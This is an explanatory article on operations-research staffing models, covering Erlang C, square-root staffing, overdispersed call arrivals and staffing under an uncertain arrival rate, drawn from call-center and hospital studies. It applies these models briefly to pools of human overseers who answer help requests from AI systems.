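# Staffing for uncertain and surging demand: from call centers to humans who answer AI systems

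## What do standard staffing formulas assume about arrivals?

In operations research, staffing is the problem of deciding how many people should be on duty to answer requests whose exact timing nobody can predict. Most of the research concerns telephone call centers, where personnel account for 60 to 70 percent of running costs, as Gans, Koole and Mandelbaum (2003) report in *Telephone Call Centers*. The same mathematics applies to bank counters, hospital wards, police patrols and the people who answer questions from AI systems. In each setting, a limited number of people handle help requests, meaning calls, questions or escalations that wait for a human to answer them.

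### Offered load and Poisson arrivals

Planners start from the offered load, which is the arrival rate multiplied by the average handling time. If 1,200 help requests arrive in an hour and each occupies a person for five minutes (1/12 of an hour), the offered load is 1,200 × 1/12 = 100. On average, 100 people would be busy if no request had to wait.

The number of people on duty has to exceed the offered load. In the example, 100 people would be enough only if a request arrived exactly every three seconds and took exactly five minutes. With any irregularity, the queue would grow without limit, because people can't use the idle time from a lull to clear the backlog from a later busy spell. The number of people above the offered load is the safety staffing. Utilization is the share of their time that people spend handling requests, and it equals the offered load divided by the number on duty.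 With 110 people in the example, safety staffing is 10 and utilization is 91%.

How much safety staffing a pool needs depends on how irregular the arrivals are. The standard formulas make the strong assumption that arrivals are Poisson, which means that requests arrive independently of one another at a known average rate. Koole and Mandelbaum (2002), in *Queueing Models of Call Centers*, explain why this is a natural starting point. A call center has many potential callers, each of whom has a very small chance of calling in any given minute and decides independently of the others. Under those conditions, arrivals will be close to Poisson.

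For Poisson arrivals, the variance of the count in any period equals its mean. In the example, an average of 100 requests arrive in five minutes, so the variance is also 100 and the standard deviation is 10. About seven in ten five-minute periods will have between 90 and 110 requests, and roughly one in forty will have more than 120. The planner can calculate all of this from the average, without measuring the variability separately, because the Poisson assumption determines the variance.

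### The Erlang C model

Erlang C is the simplest queueing model of a call center and, according to *Statistical Analysis of a Telephone Call Center* (Brown, Gans and colleagues, 2005), the most widely used. It assumes Poisson arrivals, a fixed number of people who can each handle any request, and a single queue served in order of arrival. It also assumes that no one gives up while waiting. Handling times follow an exponential distribution, in which short times are common, long ones are rare, and the standard deviation equals the mean. The model describes the queue after the arrival rate has held steady long enough for the effects of the starting conditions to fade.

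The same model applies to humans who answer AI systems. Each copy (one running instance of a model or driving system) sends help requests, and the humans who share the work of answering them, the overseer pool, take the place of the telephone agents. Handling time is the time a person needs to understand the copy's situation and reply, and the offered load is again the arrival rate multiplied by the average handling time.

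Write R for the offered load, N for the number of people on duty and ρ = R/N for utilization. The probability that a request has to wait takes two steps to compute. Let X be a Poisson count with mean R. Then:

B = P(X = N) / P(X ≤ N)

P(wait) = B / (1 − ρ(1 − B))

The intermediate quantity B is the share of requests that a pool of this size would turn away if there were no queue. For R = 100 and N = 110, the probability that X is exactly 110 is 0.0234 and the probability that it is at most 110 is 0.853, so B is about 0.0275. With ρ at 0.909, the probability of waiting is 23.7%.

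Among requests that wait at all, the average wait is the handling time divided by the safety staffing, so here it is 300 seconds divided by 10, or 30 seconds. The formulas give these results for several pools with five-minute handling times.

| Offered load | People on duty | Utilization | Requests that wait | Average wait of those that wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 101 | 99% | 88% | 5 minutes |
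| 100 | 105 | 95% | 52% | 1 minute |
| 100 | 110 | 91% | 24% | 30 seconds |
| 100 | 120 | 83% | 3% | 15 seconds |
| 1,000 | 1,032 | 97% | 22% | 9 seconds |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 91% | 0.1% | 3 seconds |

The first few people added beyond the offered load shorten waits the most. Going from 101 to 105 people cuts the typical wait from five minutes to one. Going from 110 to 120 adds more than twice as many people but saves only fifteen seconds for the requests that still wait, although far fewer of them do. By the same model, 108 people would just meet a common industry target, which is for 80% of calls to reach a person within 20 seconds.

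### The square-root rule

Planners rarely need the full formula. The square-root rule gives nearly the same answer in one line:

N = R + β√R

The planner chooses the factor β according to how much waiting is tolerable. With β = 1 and an offered load of 100, the safety staffing is √100 = 10, so the rule gives the 110 people of the example. As pools grow with β held at 1, the share of requests that wait approaches 22.3%. D'Auria (2011) proved in *A short note on the monotonicity of the Erlang C formula* that the share approaches this limit from above, so it is slightly higher in smaller pools, such as 23.7% at a load of 100.

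Choosing the factor means weighing the cost of waiting against the cost of staff. *Coping with Time-Varying Demand When Setting Staffing Requirements for a Service System* (Green, Kolesar and Whitt, 2006) suggests 2 as a rule of thumb for avoiding congestion without much idle capacity. If an hour of waiting costs ten times as much as an hour of staff time, the cheapest factor is about 1.7 by a calculation that Gans and colleagues reproduce, and the example pool would need 117 people. They also report tests in which the square-root rule was rarely more than one person away from the exact optimum under the Erlang C model. The tests did not measure how well that model describes a real day.

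If the same operation grows tenfold, to 12,000 requests an hour, its offered load becomes 1,000. The square root of 1,000 is about 31.6, so the rule gives 1,032 people. Safety staffing only about triples while the load grows tenfold. Utilization rises to 97%, yet service improves. About 22% of requests wait, and those that do wait nine seconds on average instead of thirty.

Ten separate pools of 110 people would need 1,100 people to handle the same load, 68 more than the single large pool, and would still give slower service. *Economies-of-scale in resource sharing systems* (van Leeuwaarden, Mathijsen and Zwart, 2017) points out one reason: a person in one pool can sit idle while a request waits in another, which a shared queue prevents. The other reason is that independent fluctuations partly cancel, so the standard deviation of the requests arriving in five minutes is 10% of the mean when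 the mean is 100 and only about 3% when it is 1,000.

Well-run call centers can keep agents busy and still answer many calls immediately. Gans and colleagues describe twelve linked centers of an American health insurer where the average call took 318 seconds and agents were busy 91% of the time. About 60% of callers reached an agent without delay.

Still, the large pool can run with proportionally fewer spare staff only if the planner has estimated the load accurately. If the load is 4% higher than planned, the pool of 110 has a load of 104 and six people to spare. The pool of 1,032 has a load of 1,040, which is more work than it can do, so its queue will lengthen for as long as the excess lasts.

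### Imagining unlimited staff

The square root comes from the variation in how many people would be busy at a given moment if staff were unlimited and every request got a person at once. The same reasoning can be used when arrivals are not Poisson. If every request took exactly five minutes, the number of people busy would equal the number of requests that arrived in the last five minutes. With Poisson arrivals, that number has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, the square root of the mean. Green and colleagues explain that, with such arrivals, the number busy in this system is Poisson with a mean equal to the offered load, whatever the distribution of handling times around their average.

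The infinite-server approximation models the real system as if it had unlimited servers. The planner finds the distribution of the number of busy servers and schedules its mean plus some multiple of its standard deviation. For an offered load of 100 and a multiple of 1, that is 100 + 10 = 110 servers, the same as under the square-root rule.

The approximation somewhat underestimates how many requests wait. A count that is roughly normal exceeds its mean by more than one standard deviation about 16% of the time, so the approximation predicts that 16% of requests would arrive when all 110 people are busy. The Erlang C figure is higher, at 23.7%, because a real pool can't call on extra people when everyone is busy. It therefore clears its backlog more slowly than the imaginary system would and stays full for longer. For stricter targets, the staffing error is small. If only one request in ten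 may wait, Green and colleagues put the factor at 1.28 by the approximation and 1.42 by the more careful calculation, a difference of between one and two people for a load of 100.

The approximation is valuable because it separates the logic of safety staffing from the Poisson assumption. In *Staffing under Taylor's Law*, Hong, Huang and colleagues (2023) write the general rule as the mean number of people busy plus β times the standard deviation of that number. They treat the square-root rule as the special case in which the variance equals the mean. If the standard deviation in the example were 30 instead of 10, the same factor would give 130 people. But the planner would need to know the standard deviation, which could no longer be calculated from the average number of requests.

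### A known rate and independent requests

Some of Erlang C's assumptions are fairly harmless. It assumes that handling times are exponential, which is often untrue, but in large pools their average matters much more than the shape of their distribution, provided they do not vary wildly. It also assumes that callers never hang up, whereas real callers do, which shortens the queue. The two assumptions about arrivals matter more and need testing.

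One assumption is that the planner knows the arrival rate. The rate can vary over the day. Call centers usually divide the day into periods of about half an hour, forecast the average rate for each, and apply the formula to each period, which accounts for predictable changes such as the morning peak and the quiet lunch hour. The formula doesn't account for error in the forecast itself. Green and colleagues distinguish random fluctuation around a given rate from uncertainty about the rate, and their methods address only the fluctuation. *Forecasting time series of inhomogeneous Poisson processes* (2008), a study of call forecasting at an American bank, notes that square-root staffing works well in practice only with accurate predictions of the load, and of the arrival rate in particular.

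The other assumption is that requests are independent, so one arrival doesn't make another more or less likely. Koole and Mandelbaum observe that showing a telephone number in a television commercial violates this assumption, because many viewers react to the same event. The planner at least knows when the commercial will run. Green and colleagues mention harder cases, such as the calls that flood a brokerage after political or economic news and the demand on emergency services after a large accident. They acknowledge the need to plan for such bursts but leave them out of their analysis.

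These assumptions can fail separately. The forecast average can be wrong even if callers act independently, and requests can come in clumps even if the average is right. Hong and colleagues stress that the square-root rule depends on Poisson arrivals, which data from large service systems increasingly contradict. An hour with 1,200 separate requests and an hour with sixty bursts of twenty have the same arrival rate and the same offered load of 100, so the square-root rule with factor 1 gives 110 people for both.

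## How much more variable than Poisson are real arrivals?

A planner can check the Poisson assumption with a year of call records. For one half-hour of the week, say Tuesdays from 10:00 to 10:30, the planner counts the calls on each Tuesday and computes the mean and variance of those fifty or so counts. The variance divided by the mean, called the index of dispersion, will be close to 1 if callers act independently and the rate is the same every Tuesday. If the index is greater than 1, the counts are overdispersed.

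Call-center counts are usually overdispersed. In *On the Modeling and Forecasting of Call Center Arrivals*, Ibrahim, L'Ecuyer and colleagues (2012) reviewed earlier measurements, including those of Jongbloed and Koole (2001) and of Avramidis, Deslauriers and L'Ecuyer (2004), and reported variances much larger than the means, sometimes by a factor of five or more. That factor is hard to interpret without the counting interval, because the same call center can have a variance-to-mean ratio of 2 for five-minute counts and 13 for hourly counts.

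### When the rate itself is random

The usual explanation for the extra variability is that callers act independently, but on some days all of them are more likely to call. Arrivals then follow a Cox process, which is a Poisson process whose rate is itself random. *Asymptotic analysis of infinite-server queues driven by a Cox process* (2026) gives the example of emergency calls about fires, which become more frequent in hot, dry or windy weather.

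Ibrahim and colleagues credit Whitt (1999) with a simple way to model this, which is to multiply the forecast by a random "busyness factor" G with mean 1. Here λ is the average count in the period and c is the standard deviation of G. Because G has mean 1, c is also its coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). If c is 0.1, the true rate is typically about 10% above or below the forecast.

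Once G has taken its value for the day, the count is Poisson with mean λG, so its variance is also λG. The variance over many days is the sum of two parts:

- the average variance within a day, which is the average of λG, or λ
- the variance of the daily mean λG from one day to another, which is c²λ²

Adding them gives

variance = λ + c²λ²

index of dispersion = 1 + c²λ

The term λ is the Poisson variance that would remain if the planner knew the rate exactly, and c²λ² is the variance added by not knowing it. The two are equal when λ = 1/c². Above that count, rate uncertainty contributes more variance than Poisson noise, and the threshold is low for realistic forecast errors.

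| Uncertainty of the rate (c) | Threshold 1/c² | Index at a mean of 100 | Index at a mean of 1,000 | Standard deviation at a mean of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 1 | 1 | 3.2% of the mean |
| 5% | 400 | 1.25 | 3.5 | 5.9% |
| 10% | 100 | 2 | 11 | 10.5% |
| 20% | 25 | 5 | 41 | 20.2% |

Large pools lose much of their advantage under this model. If the rate is uncertain by 10%, raising the mean count from 100 to 1,000 reduces the standard deviation only from 14.1% to 10.5% of the mean. It can't fall below 10% however large the pool becomes, because a factor that raises everyone's chance of calling doesn't cancel out the way independent fluctuations do.

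The formula also explains why the index depends on the length of the period. A center with 1,200 calls an hour and a c of 10% has an index of 2 for five-minute counts, which average 100, and an index of 13 for hourly counts. To compare studies, it is better to solve for c:

c² = (variance − mean) / mean²

For staffing, the relevant mean count is the offered load, so a 10% uncertainty in the arrival rate causes more variation than Poisson noise in any pool with an offered load above 100.

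Overdispersion can have causes other than a random rate. The 2026 paper on Cox processes contrasts a random rate with self-exciting arrivals, in which each request makes further requests more likely. Batch arrivals also cause overdispersion: sixty separate bursts of twenty requests give an index of about 20, even if the planner knows the rate of bursts exactly. A planner can't distinguish these causes using an index computed from one set of counts.

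### Measurements from banks and hospitals

Brown and colleagues had a record of every call to a small Israeli bank's call center in 1999. They asked whether the day of the week was enough to predict the number of calls. For stock-trading calls on weekdays in November and December, they found the means and variances below. The last two columns are calculated from the formulas above.

| Day | Dates | Mean calls per day | Variance | Index of dispersion | Implied c |
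|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday | 8 | 163 | 475 | 2.9 | 11% |
| Monday | 9 | 189 | 1,052 | 5.6 | 16% |
| Tuesday | 9 | 200 | 904 | 4.5 | 13% |
| Wednesday | 9 | 185 | 484 | 2.6 | 9% |
| Thursday | 9 | 184 | 319 | 1.7 | 6% |

Eight or nine dates give only a rough estimate of a variance, so the differences between weekdays may be due to chance. To test whether chance could also explain the excess over Poisson variance, Brown and colleagues took the square root of each count, because the square root of a Poisson count has a variance of about one quarter, whatever the mean. If arrivals were Poisson, four times the sum of the squared deviations of those square roots should be close to the number of dates minus one. For Mondays it should have been about 8 but was 42. They could reject a Poisson distribution for every day except Thursday, and for all five days together the probability of so large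 an excess by chance was at most 0.00005.

They also tested regular calls between 7:00 and 8:00, because early-morning callers might be more predictable. The statistic was 143, compared with about 39 expected under the Poisson model.

Busier centers have much larger indices, as the formula predicts. Maman (2009), in *Uncertainty in the Demand for Service*, studied another Israeli bank data set, covering 263 regular weekdays between April 2007 and April 2008. She found that the coefficient of variation of half-hourly call counts was far above the Poisson value throughout the day. From 14:30 to 15:00 on Mondays, the bank received 908 calls on average. Poisson arrivals would have had a coefficient of variation of 3.3%, while her fitted distribution has one of about 15% and an index of 20. For a half-hour starting at 10:00 with an average of 1,726 calls, the coefficient of variation is 2.4% for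 Poisson arrivals and about 19% for the fitted distribution, whose index is close to 60.

Maman fitted a model from Jongbloed and Koole in which the random rate follows a gamma distribution, one of a flexible family of skewed distributions for positive quantities. She tested it on 192 combinations of half-hour and weekday group and rejected it for only 13. The model therefore describes the whole distribution of counts at this bank quite well, not just its variance.

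Hospital data look different. Maman also analyzed 194 weeks of arrivals at an Israeli emergency department and found hourly counts only slightly more variable than Poisson. Liu, Kuhl and colleagues (2015) cite an index of about 1.5 for an Israeli emergency department, after allowing for the day of the week. They also describe a South Korean clinic where arrivals are less variable than Poisson, with an index near 0.5, because appointments space the patients out.

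Small counts can hide rate uncertainty that would dominate in a larger operation, so hourly data that look close to Poisson don't show that an emergency department's rate is predictable. Hourly arrivals in Maman's data averaged at most about thirty, and at a mean of thirty a c of 10% gives an index of only 1.3. Overdispersion appeared when she counted arrivals over whole days.

### Taylor's law

If c is constant, the standard deviation of large counts should rise in proportion to the mean. Several researchers have checked this by comparing periods of the day at a single center. Average counts differ between the quiet night hours and the morning peak, so the comparison shows how variance changes with volume.

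Hong and colleagues did this for New York City's 311 line, which residents call about city services. They took 96 weekdays between July and November 2017, divided each day into 144 ten-minute periods, and computed the mean and variance of the count in each period across the days. They then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the variance against the logarithm of the mean. A straight line on such a plot means that the variance is proportional to a power of the mean:

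variance ∝ mean^(1 + α)

This relation is called Taylor's law, after an ecologist who found it in 1961 in counts of animal populations, and α is called the Taylor exponent. For the 311 line, α was about 0.21, and the fit accounted for 97.74% of the variation in the logarithm of the variance.

An exponent of 0 means the index of dispersion stays the same as volume grows, as it does for Poisson arrivals. An exponent of 1 means the index grows in proportion to volume, as it does under the random-rate formula once counts are large. With an exponent of 0.21, doubling the average count raises the index by about 16%.

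Other centers have higher exponents. Zhang, Hong and Zhang (2014), in *Scaling and Modeling of Call Center Arrivals*, applied the same method to ten-minute counts from a large American bank on 21 weekdays in July 2001 and found an exponent of 0.63. Other months of 2001 and 2002 gave similar results. Maman plotted the standard deviation instead of the variance, and her slopes for half-hour counts convert to exponents of about 0.61 and 0.75 for two parts of the day. The table shows the effect of a tenfold increase in volume under some of these values.

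| Taylor exponent | Variance | Standard deviation | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (includes Poisson) | × 10 | × 3.2 | falls to 32% of its old value |
| 0.21 (New York 311) | × 16 | × 4.0 | falls to 40% |
| 0.63 (American bank) | × 43 | × 6.5 | falls to 65% |
| 1 (constant c, large counts) | × 100 | × 10 | stays the same |

The exponent describes how variability grows, not how large it is, so a center with α = 0 could have an index of 20 at every hour. Hong and colleagues' plot of the 311 data shows far more variability at peak hours than Poisson arrivals would have, even though the exponent is modest.

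The random-rate formula, λ + c²λ², can itself look like a power of λ with an exponent between 1 and 2, because the variance grows like λ at small counts and like λ² at large ones. The excellent fits are therefore weaker evidence than they seem for Hong and colleagues' view that an intermediate exponent is a property of large service systems that the formula doesn't capture.

A hypothetical center has half-hour averages ranging from 20 calls at night to 1,700 at the peak, with a constant c of 15%. A line from its quietest to its busiest half-hour would give an exponent of 0.74. Five-minute counts from the same center would give 0.43. Maman's bank had a similar pattern, with exponents of about 0.45 and 0.59 for five-minute counts and higher ones for half-hours. In *Queueing Models with Uncertain Arrival Rate*, Maman, Mandelbaum and Zeltyn (2010) list the dependence on period length as an open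 problem. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate depends on period length and call their method heuristic.

The difference between the two formulas matters mainly for extrapolation. Both fit well within the range of volumes a center has already seen, so a planner can use either there. For an operation ten times larger, growth would still smooth out most of the variability if the true exponent were 0.21, but almost none if c were constant. Staffing rules based on these formulas differ accordingly.

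### Busy mornings and busy afternoons

So far c has described one period at a time. Ibrahim and colleagues note that call-center counts in different periods of the same day also tend to be positively correlated. If the morning is busier than forecast, the afternoon probably will be too. The correlation is usually weaker between periods further apart.

A single busyness factor for the whole day produces such a correlation automatically. For two periods with the same average count λ, it is

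correlation = c² / (c² + 1/λ)

When c is 10%, this is 0.5 for periods that average 100 calls and 0.91 for periods that average 1,000. In small counts, Poisson noise masks the common factor.

The correlation makes the daily total much more variable. Suppose a center is open for 22 half-hours, each with an average of 100 calls and a c of 10%. If every half-hour had an independent factor, highs and lows would tend to cancel, and the daily total, which averages 2,200, would have a standard deviation of 66. With one factor for the whole day, the standard deviation is 225. Each half-hour's count has the same variance in both cases, so a planner who looked only at individual half-hours would not notice the difference.

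Real centers lie between these extremes. Jongbloed and Koole gave each period an independent factor, which implies no correlation within the day. Avramidis, Deslauriers and L'Ecuyer found that a single factor for the whole day makes the periods too strongly correlated. They proposed two alternatives with weaker correlations, but according to Ibrahim and colleagues even those were stronger than the correlations in real data. None of these models makes the correlation fade as periods get further apart. Channouf and L'Ecuyer later fitted the correlations separately from the variability of each period, and matched data from three call centers more closely.

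Similar dependence can link different kinds of request. Ibrahim and colleagues note that in a multilingual call center, the same service request may come in several languages, so their queues tend to be busy together. They warn that ignoring this can lead to serious overloads, particularly if some agents serve more than one language. For example, English calls may surge when the bilingual agents are already busy with French ones.

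### Is overdispersion an artifact of pooling different days?

The main objection to all these measurements is that they pool days with different arrival rates. If the rate was 900 calls an hour in one week and 1,100 in the next, an analyst who pools the weeks will find overdispersion even if arrivals in each week were Poisson.

In *Are Call Center and Hospital Arrivals Well Modeled by Nonhomogeneous Poisson Processes?* (2014), Kim and Whitt show that this happens in practice. (A nonhomogeneous Poisson process is one whose rate changes over time in a fixed way, for example with the time of day.) Their first tests rejected the Poisson model for calls to a bank and arrivals at a hospital emergency department, and they found three reasons. The records gave rounded arrival times, for example to the nearest second. Some time intervals were so long that the rate changed substantially within them.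 The analysis also combined the same hours of the same weekday over several weeks that had different rates. After they dealt with these problems, both data sets were consistent with Poisson arrivals.

Brown and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about the Israeli bank. They divided the day into six-minute blocks, short enough for the rate to be almost constant. If arrivals in a block are Poisson, then for a given number of calls, the arrival times should be scattered uniformly over the block. The 420 regular calls that arrived between 11:12 and 11:18 on weekdays in November and December passed this test easily. In a test on more than 48,000 regular calls, they found a very small departure from the model. With 22,000 calls, a departure of the same size would have been only borderline significant. *Can Customer Arrival Rates Be Modelled by Sine Waves?* calls it remarkable that such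 a simple model agrees with real arrivals.

These findings are consistent with the overdispersion that the same researchers found in daily totals, because the block test takes the number of calls in each block as given and examines only their timing. If one Tuesday had twice as many calls as the next, both could pass. The tests show that callers act nearly independently once the rate is fixed, which the random-rate formula also assumes. So the objection correctly identifies the source of the extra variance, and it supports the formula λ + c²λ² as a description of pooled counts.

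Whether the planner can ignore that variance depends on what the planner knows in advance. If the weeks with 1,100 calls an hour, rather than 900, are those in which the company sends out its bills, the planner can forecast each week's rate correctly and face only Poisson noise, with a standard deviation of 30 to 33. If the planner can't tell beforehand which weeks will be busy, the best forecast is always 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 105.

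By this standard, some published measurements overstate the uncertainty. The 311 study calculated variance across all weekdays from July to November, so it counted predictable differences between Mondays and Fridays, or between summer and autumn, as variability. The American bank figures also mix different weekdays, though all 21 days were in July. Maman separated weekdays with different patterns but combined data from a whole year. The 1999 stock-trading figures are harder to dismiss, since they compare Mondays only with other Mondays within two months, and c was still as high as 16%.

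Newer research hasn't removed the ambiguity. Du, Honnappa and Rao (2026), in *Neural Diffusion Intensity Models for Point Process Data*, plot ten-minute counts from a large American bank's call center and find the variance well above the mean. They model the arrival rate as changing randomly over the day and use a neural network to learn how it moves. This can describe the variability more accurately, but it doesn't show how much of it a forecaster could have predicted. *A nonparametric test for Cox processes* (2016) suggests that factors outside the call records, such as the weather or the number of recently opened accounts, might explain part of the overdispersion in the Israeli bank's Internet-assistance calls.

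### What a better forecast removes

Making forecasts and measuring their errors separates foreseeable from unforeseeable variation. Ibrahim and colleagues did this with 275 working days of half-hour counts from the call center of a major Canadian company, from October 2009 to November 2010. They forecast each half-hour of the final months two weeks ahead and again one day ahead, using only data available at the time.

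They compared four methods. The fixed-effects model predicts each count from the weekday and the time of day. The mixed-effects model adds a random level for each day, which tends to persist into the next day, and lets errors persist from one half-hour to another. The third method splits the company's own forecast of the daily total into half-hours by historical shares. The fourth is Holt-Winters smoothing, a standard technique that gives more weight to recent observations.

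| Method | Typical error two weeks ahead | Typical error one day ahead | Counts inside the 95% intervals (two weeks / one day) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed effects | 40.3 | 35.7 | 52% / 50% |
| Mixed effects | 41.7 | 30.4 | 96% / 95% |
| Company forecast, split | 45.8 | 33.9 | not available |
| Holt-Winters | 67.0 | 60.7 | not available |

Ibrahim and colleagues label the errors as mean squared errors, but the figures must be root mean squared errors. Half-hour counts at this center ran into the hundreds, so Poisson noise alone would produce mean squared errors in the hundreds even if the forecaster knew every rate exactly. The table therefore lists the figures as errors in calls per half-hour.

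Two weeks ahead, the simple fixed-effects model was the most accurate, and the extra detail of the mixed-effects model did not help. One day ahead, the mixed-effects model was clearly best. It could use the fact that busy days tend to follow busy days. The correlation between the counts on a Thursday and the following Friday was 0.80, and even between Monday and Tuesday it was 0.48. The typical error fell from 40.3 calls for the best two-week forecast to 30.4 for the best one-day forecast, a reduction of about 43% in squared error.

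Most of the remaining error was still not Poisson noise. The squared error of the best day-ahead forecast was about 920. In the two weeks of data that Ibrahim and colleagues plot, no half-hour had more than about 450 calls, so Poisson noise can account for at most half of that error. If an average half-hour had 200 calls, the rest of the error would correspond to a c of about 13% one day ahead and 19% two weeks ahead. With a c of 13%, rate uncertainty adds more variance than Poisson noise in any period that averages more than about 60 calls.

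A model that combined recent call counts with the company's information about marketing campaigns and price increases might reduce these figures further. Ibrahim and colleagues didn't give their statistical models that information. The company's own forecasters had it, but their forecasts were less accurate than the mixed-effects model's at both horizons, so it isn't a substitute for recent call counts.

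The coverage figures are in some ways more worrying than the errors, because the fixed-effects model's 95% intervals contained the actual count only about half the time. Yet two weeks ahead this model had the most accurate point forecasts of the four. A planner who judged it only by its average error would choose it and then badly underestimate the risk of a busy day. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, commercial software and call-center managers usually rely on point forecasts alone, which give no estimate of c.

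Timing also limits the value of the better day-ahead forecast, because call centers typically assign agents to shifts one to three weeks in advance. At that point, the planner at the Canadian company would still have faced an error of about 40 calls per half-hour.

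## How many people does an uncertain rate require?

Suppose a planner expects an offered load of 1,000, but past forecasts have typically been wrong by about 10%. The true load might then follow a normal distribution with a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 100. If the planner ignores this uncertainty and uses the square-root rule with factor 1, the pool will have 1,032 people. In about 37% of periods, the load will be more than they can handle.

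The rule fails because its standard deviation leaves out the uncertainty in the rate. With unlimited staff, the number of people busy would have a variance of 11,000, of which 1,000 comes from Poisson noise and 100² = 10,000 from the uncertain rate. The standard deviation would be about 105, and the 32 extra people cover less than a third of that.

An overloaded pool falls steadily behind. If the load is 1,100 and each request takes five minutes, 13,200 requests arrive per hour and 1,032 people can answer only 12,384. After half an hour about 400 requests are waiting, and a new one waits about two minutes. Busy afternoons tend to follow busy mornings, so the excess may last much longer. After four hours a new request would wait 16 minutes if nobody gave up.

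Many callers do give up, which shortens the queue but leaves them without an answer. Researchers simulated three call centers where callers could hang up. Each center expected 1,000 calls an hour, and calls took ten minutes on average to handle, so the offered load was 167. If no agent was free, one caller in twenty hung up at once, and the others waited between one and five minutes before giving up. The centers differed only in their targets, and therefore in their number of agents. The researchers then varied the average call volume by up to 20% above or below the forecast.

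| Agents | Target | Result when volume was 20% above forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 160 | Agents busy 96% of the time | Hang-ups rose from about 8% to over 20% |
| 170 | Average wait under 2 seconds, under 5% hang-ups | Average wait roughly doubled |
| 194 | 99% of callers wait less than 3 seconds | Under 78% waited less than 3 seconds |

Even the center with 194 agents, 27 more than its offered load, had too few when the load rose to 200. It also missed its target by more than five percentage points when the forecast was right on average but the rate varied widely during the day. The center with 160 agents had too many when volume was 20% below forecast, so they were busy about 12 percentage points less of the time. A manager whose bonus depended on keeping agents busy would have a reason to forecast too few calls.

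### Averaging over the possible rates

The simplest remedy is to apply the standard queueing formulas at several arrival rates. Whitt (2005), in *Staffing a Call Center with Uncertain Arrival Rate and Absenteeism*, lists the possible rates with their probabilities, computes the pool's performance at each rate, and takes the weighted average. The planner can then try different pool sizes until the average is acceptable.

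For example, suppose the load is equally likely to be 880, 1,000 or 1,120, with a standard deviation of 98. With 1,032 people, almost no request waits when the load is 880, about 22% wait when it is 1,000, and practically all wait when it is 1,120 because the queue keeps growing. The average is (0 + 22 + 100) / 3, or about 41%. A planner who averaged the loads first would get 1,000 and predict 22%.

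The same calculation for the normally distributed load gives an average of about 46% with 1,032 people. Bringing it back to 22% takes about 1,100 people, so the uncertainty roughly triples the safety staffing, from 32 people to about 100.

Averaging over the possible rates works for the probability of waiting but not for the length of the wait. In the Erlang C model, where nobody hangs up, the queue grows without limit when the load exceeds the number of people. If there is any chance of such an overload, the average wait over all possible rates is infinite. Whitt therefore uses a model in which callers hang up, so that the queue settles at some length even during an overload. An overseer pool's queue would keep growing during an overload if the AI copies that need help keep waiting.

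Whitt also gives an example with costs, in which the load is 100, 110 or 120 with equal probability and callers' patience averages as long as a call. Each answered call earns 1, each person costs 0.7 per average call length, and both hang-ups and waiting cost 2.5 per unit. The best pool has 126 people. A planner who assumed the highest load to be safe would choose 132, six more than the best number, and expect a net return of 23.5, but the best achievable return with the uncertain load is 17.0. In this example, having a few people too many costs less than having a few too few.

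### A good average can hide bad days

A planner can't tell from an average over all periods how often service will be poor. In *Forecast Errors in Service Systems*, Steckley, Henderson and Mehrotra (2007) found that errors in forecasts of the arrival rate can be large compared with the fluctuations of a Poisson process, and that planners who ignore these errors usually predict better service than callers get. They distinguish the share of all calls that a center answers promptly in the long run from the share in a single period, which varies from one period to the next.

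Busy periods also contain more requests, so they count for more in the long-run share of requests that wait. In the example with three possible loads, the share that waits averages 41% across periods, but about 45% of all requests wait, because every request waits in the busiest period.

The table shows several measures for the normally distributed load. The target is that no more than 22% of requests wait, which is what the square-root rule is meant to achieve. The calculation assumes that each load lasts long enough to have its full effect on the queue.

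| People on duty | Periods with more work than the pool can do | Average share waiting, over periods | Share of all requests that wait | Periods that meet the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,032 | 37% | 46% | 50% | 50% |
| 1,100 | 16% | 22% | 25% | 75% |
| 1,162 | 5% | 8% | 10% | 90% |

A pool of 1,100 meets the target on average, but service in any given period is rarely close to that average. In half of all periods the load is at most 1,000, and no more than about one request in a thousand waits. In one period out of six the queue grows until the load falls. The excellent periods offset the terrible ones in the average, but requests that arrive in a terrible period still get poor service.

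A planner who cares about bad periods can limit how often they occur. In *Staffing Call-Centers With Uncertain Demand Forecasts*, Gurvich, Luedtke and Tezcan (2010) use a chance constraint, which requires the pool to meet its service target with high probability, such as 90%, over the possible arrival rates. They contrast this with the earlier practice of requiring good performance on average.

For a single pool, the calculation has two steps. The planner finds the load that has only a 10% chance of being exceeded, which is 1,000 + 1.28 × 100 = 1,128, and then applies the square-root rule to that load as if it were certain:

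1,128 + √1,128 ≈ 1,162 people

The first step adds 128 people for the uncertain rate, and the second adds 34 for the random timing of requests. With 1,162 people, average utilization is about 86%, compared with 97% for a pool of 1,032 at a known load of 1,000.

The problem is harder when a center has several kinds of request and several groups of agents, because many combinations of group sizes can meet a 90% requirement. A center might have many English speakers and few bilingual agents, or the reverse. Gurvich and colleagues first use a simplified model without random timing to find the cheapest combinations that meet the requirement. They then solve a limited number of ordinary staffing problems with known arrival rates. The resulting plan meets the requirement and is nearly the cheapest possible for large centers.

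### Weighing idle staff against unmet demand

The 90% in the last example was arbitrary. A planner who can put a price on unmet demand can use that price to set the percentage. This reasoning comes from the newsvendor problem in inventory theory, in which a seller must decide how many newspapers to buy before knowing how many customers will come. The seller loses money on unsold papers and on customers who leave without one.

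Suppose that a person costs $30 an hour and answers 12 requests an hour, and that each unanswered request costs $10. One more person would save 12 × $10 = $120 an hour whenever the pool is overloaded, and nothing otherwise. The expected saving is $120 multiplied by the probability of overload. Adding people is worthwhile until that product falls to $30, which happens when the probability of overload is 25%. In general, the best pool size N satisfies

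P(load > N) = cost of one person / loss that one fully busy person prevents

The normally distributed load has a 25% chance of exceeding 1,000 + 0.67 × 100 = 1,067 people, so the rule sets staffing at that level. *A Method for Staffing Large Call Centers Based on Stochastic Fluid Models* (Harrison and Zeevi, 2004) derives this rule, and Whitt obtains a similar one with additional terms for revenue and waiting.

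The table shows the rule's results at several prices. The last column shows how much more the original pool of 1,032 would cost, counting wages and unanswered requests.

| Cost of an unanswered request | Acceptable chance of overload | Best pool size | Extra cost of having only 1,032 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 50% | 1,000 | 0.4% |
| $10 | 25% | 1,067 | 0.8% |
| $25 | 10% | 1,128 | 10% |
| $50 | 5% | 1,164 | 29% |
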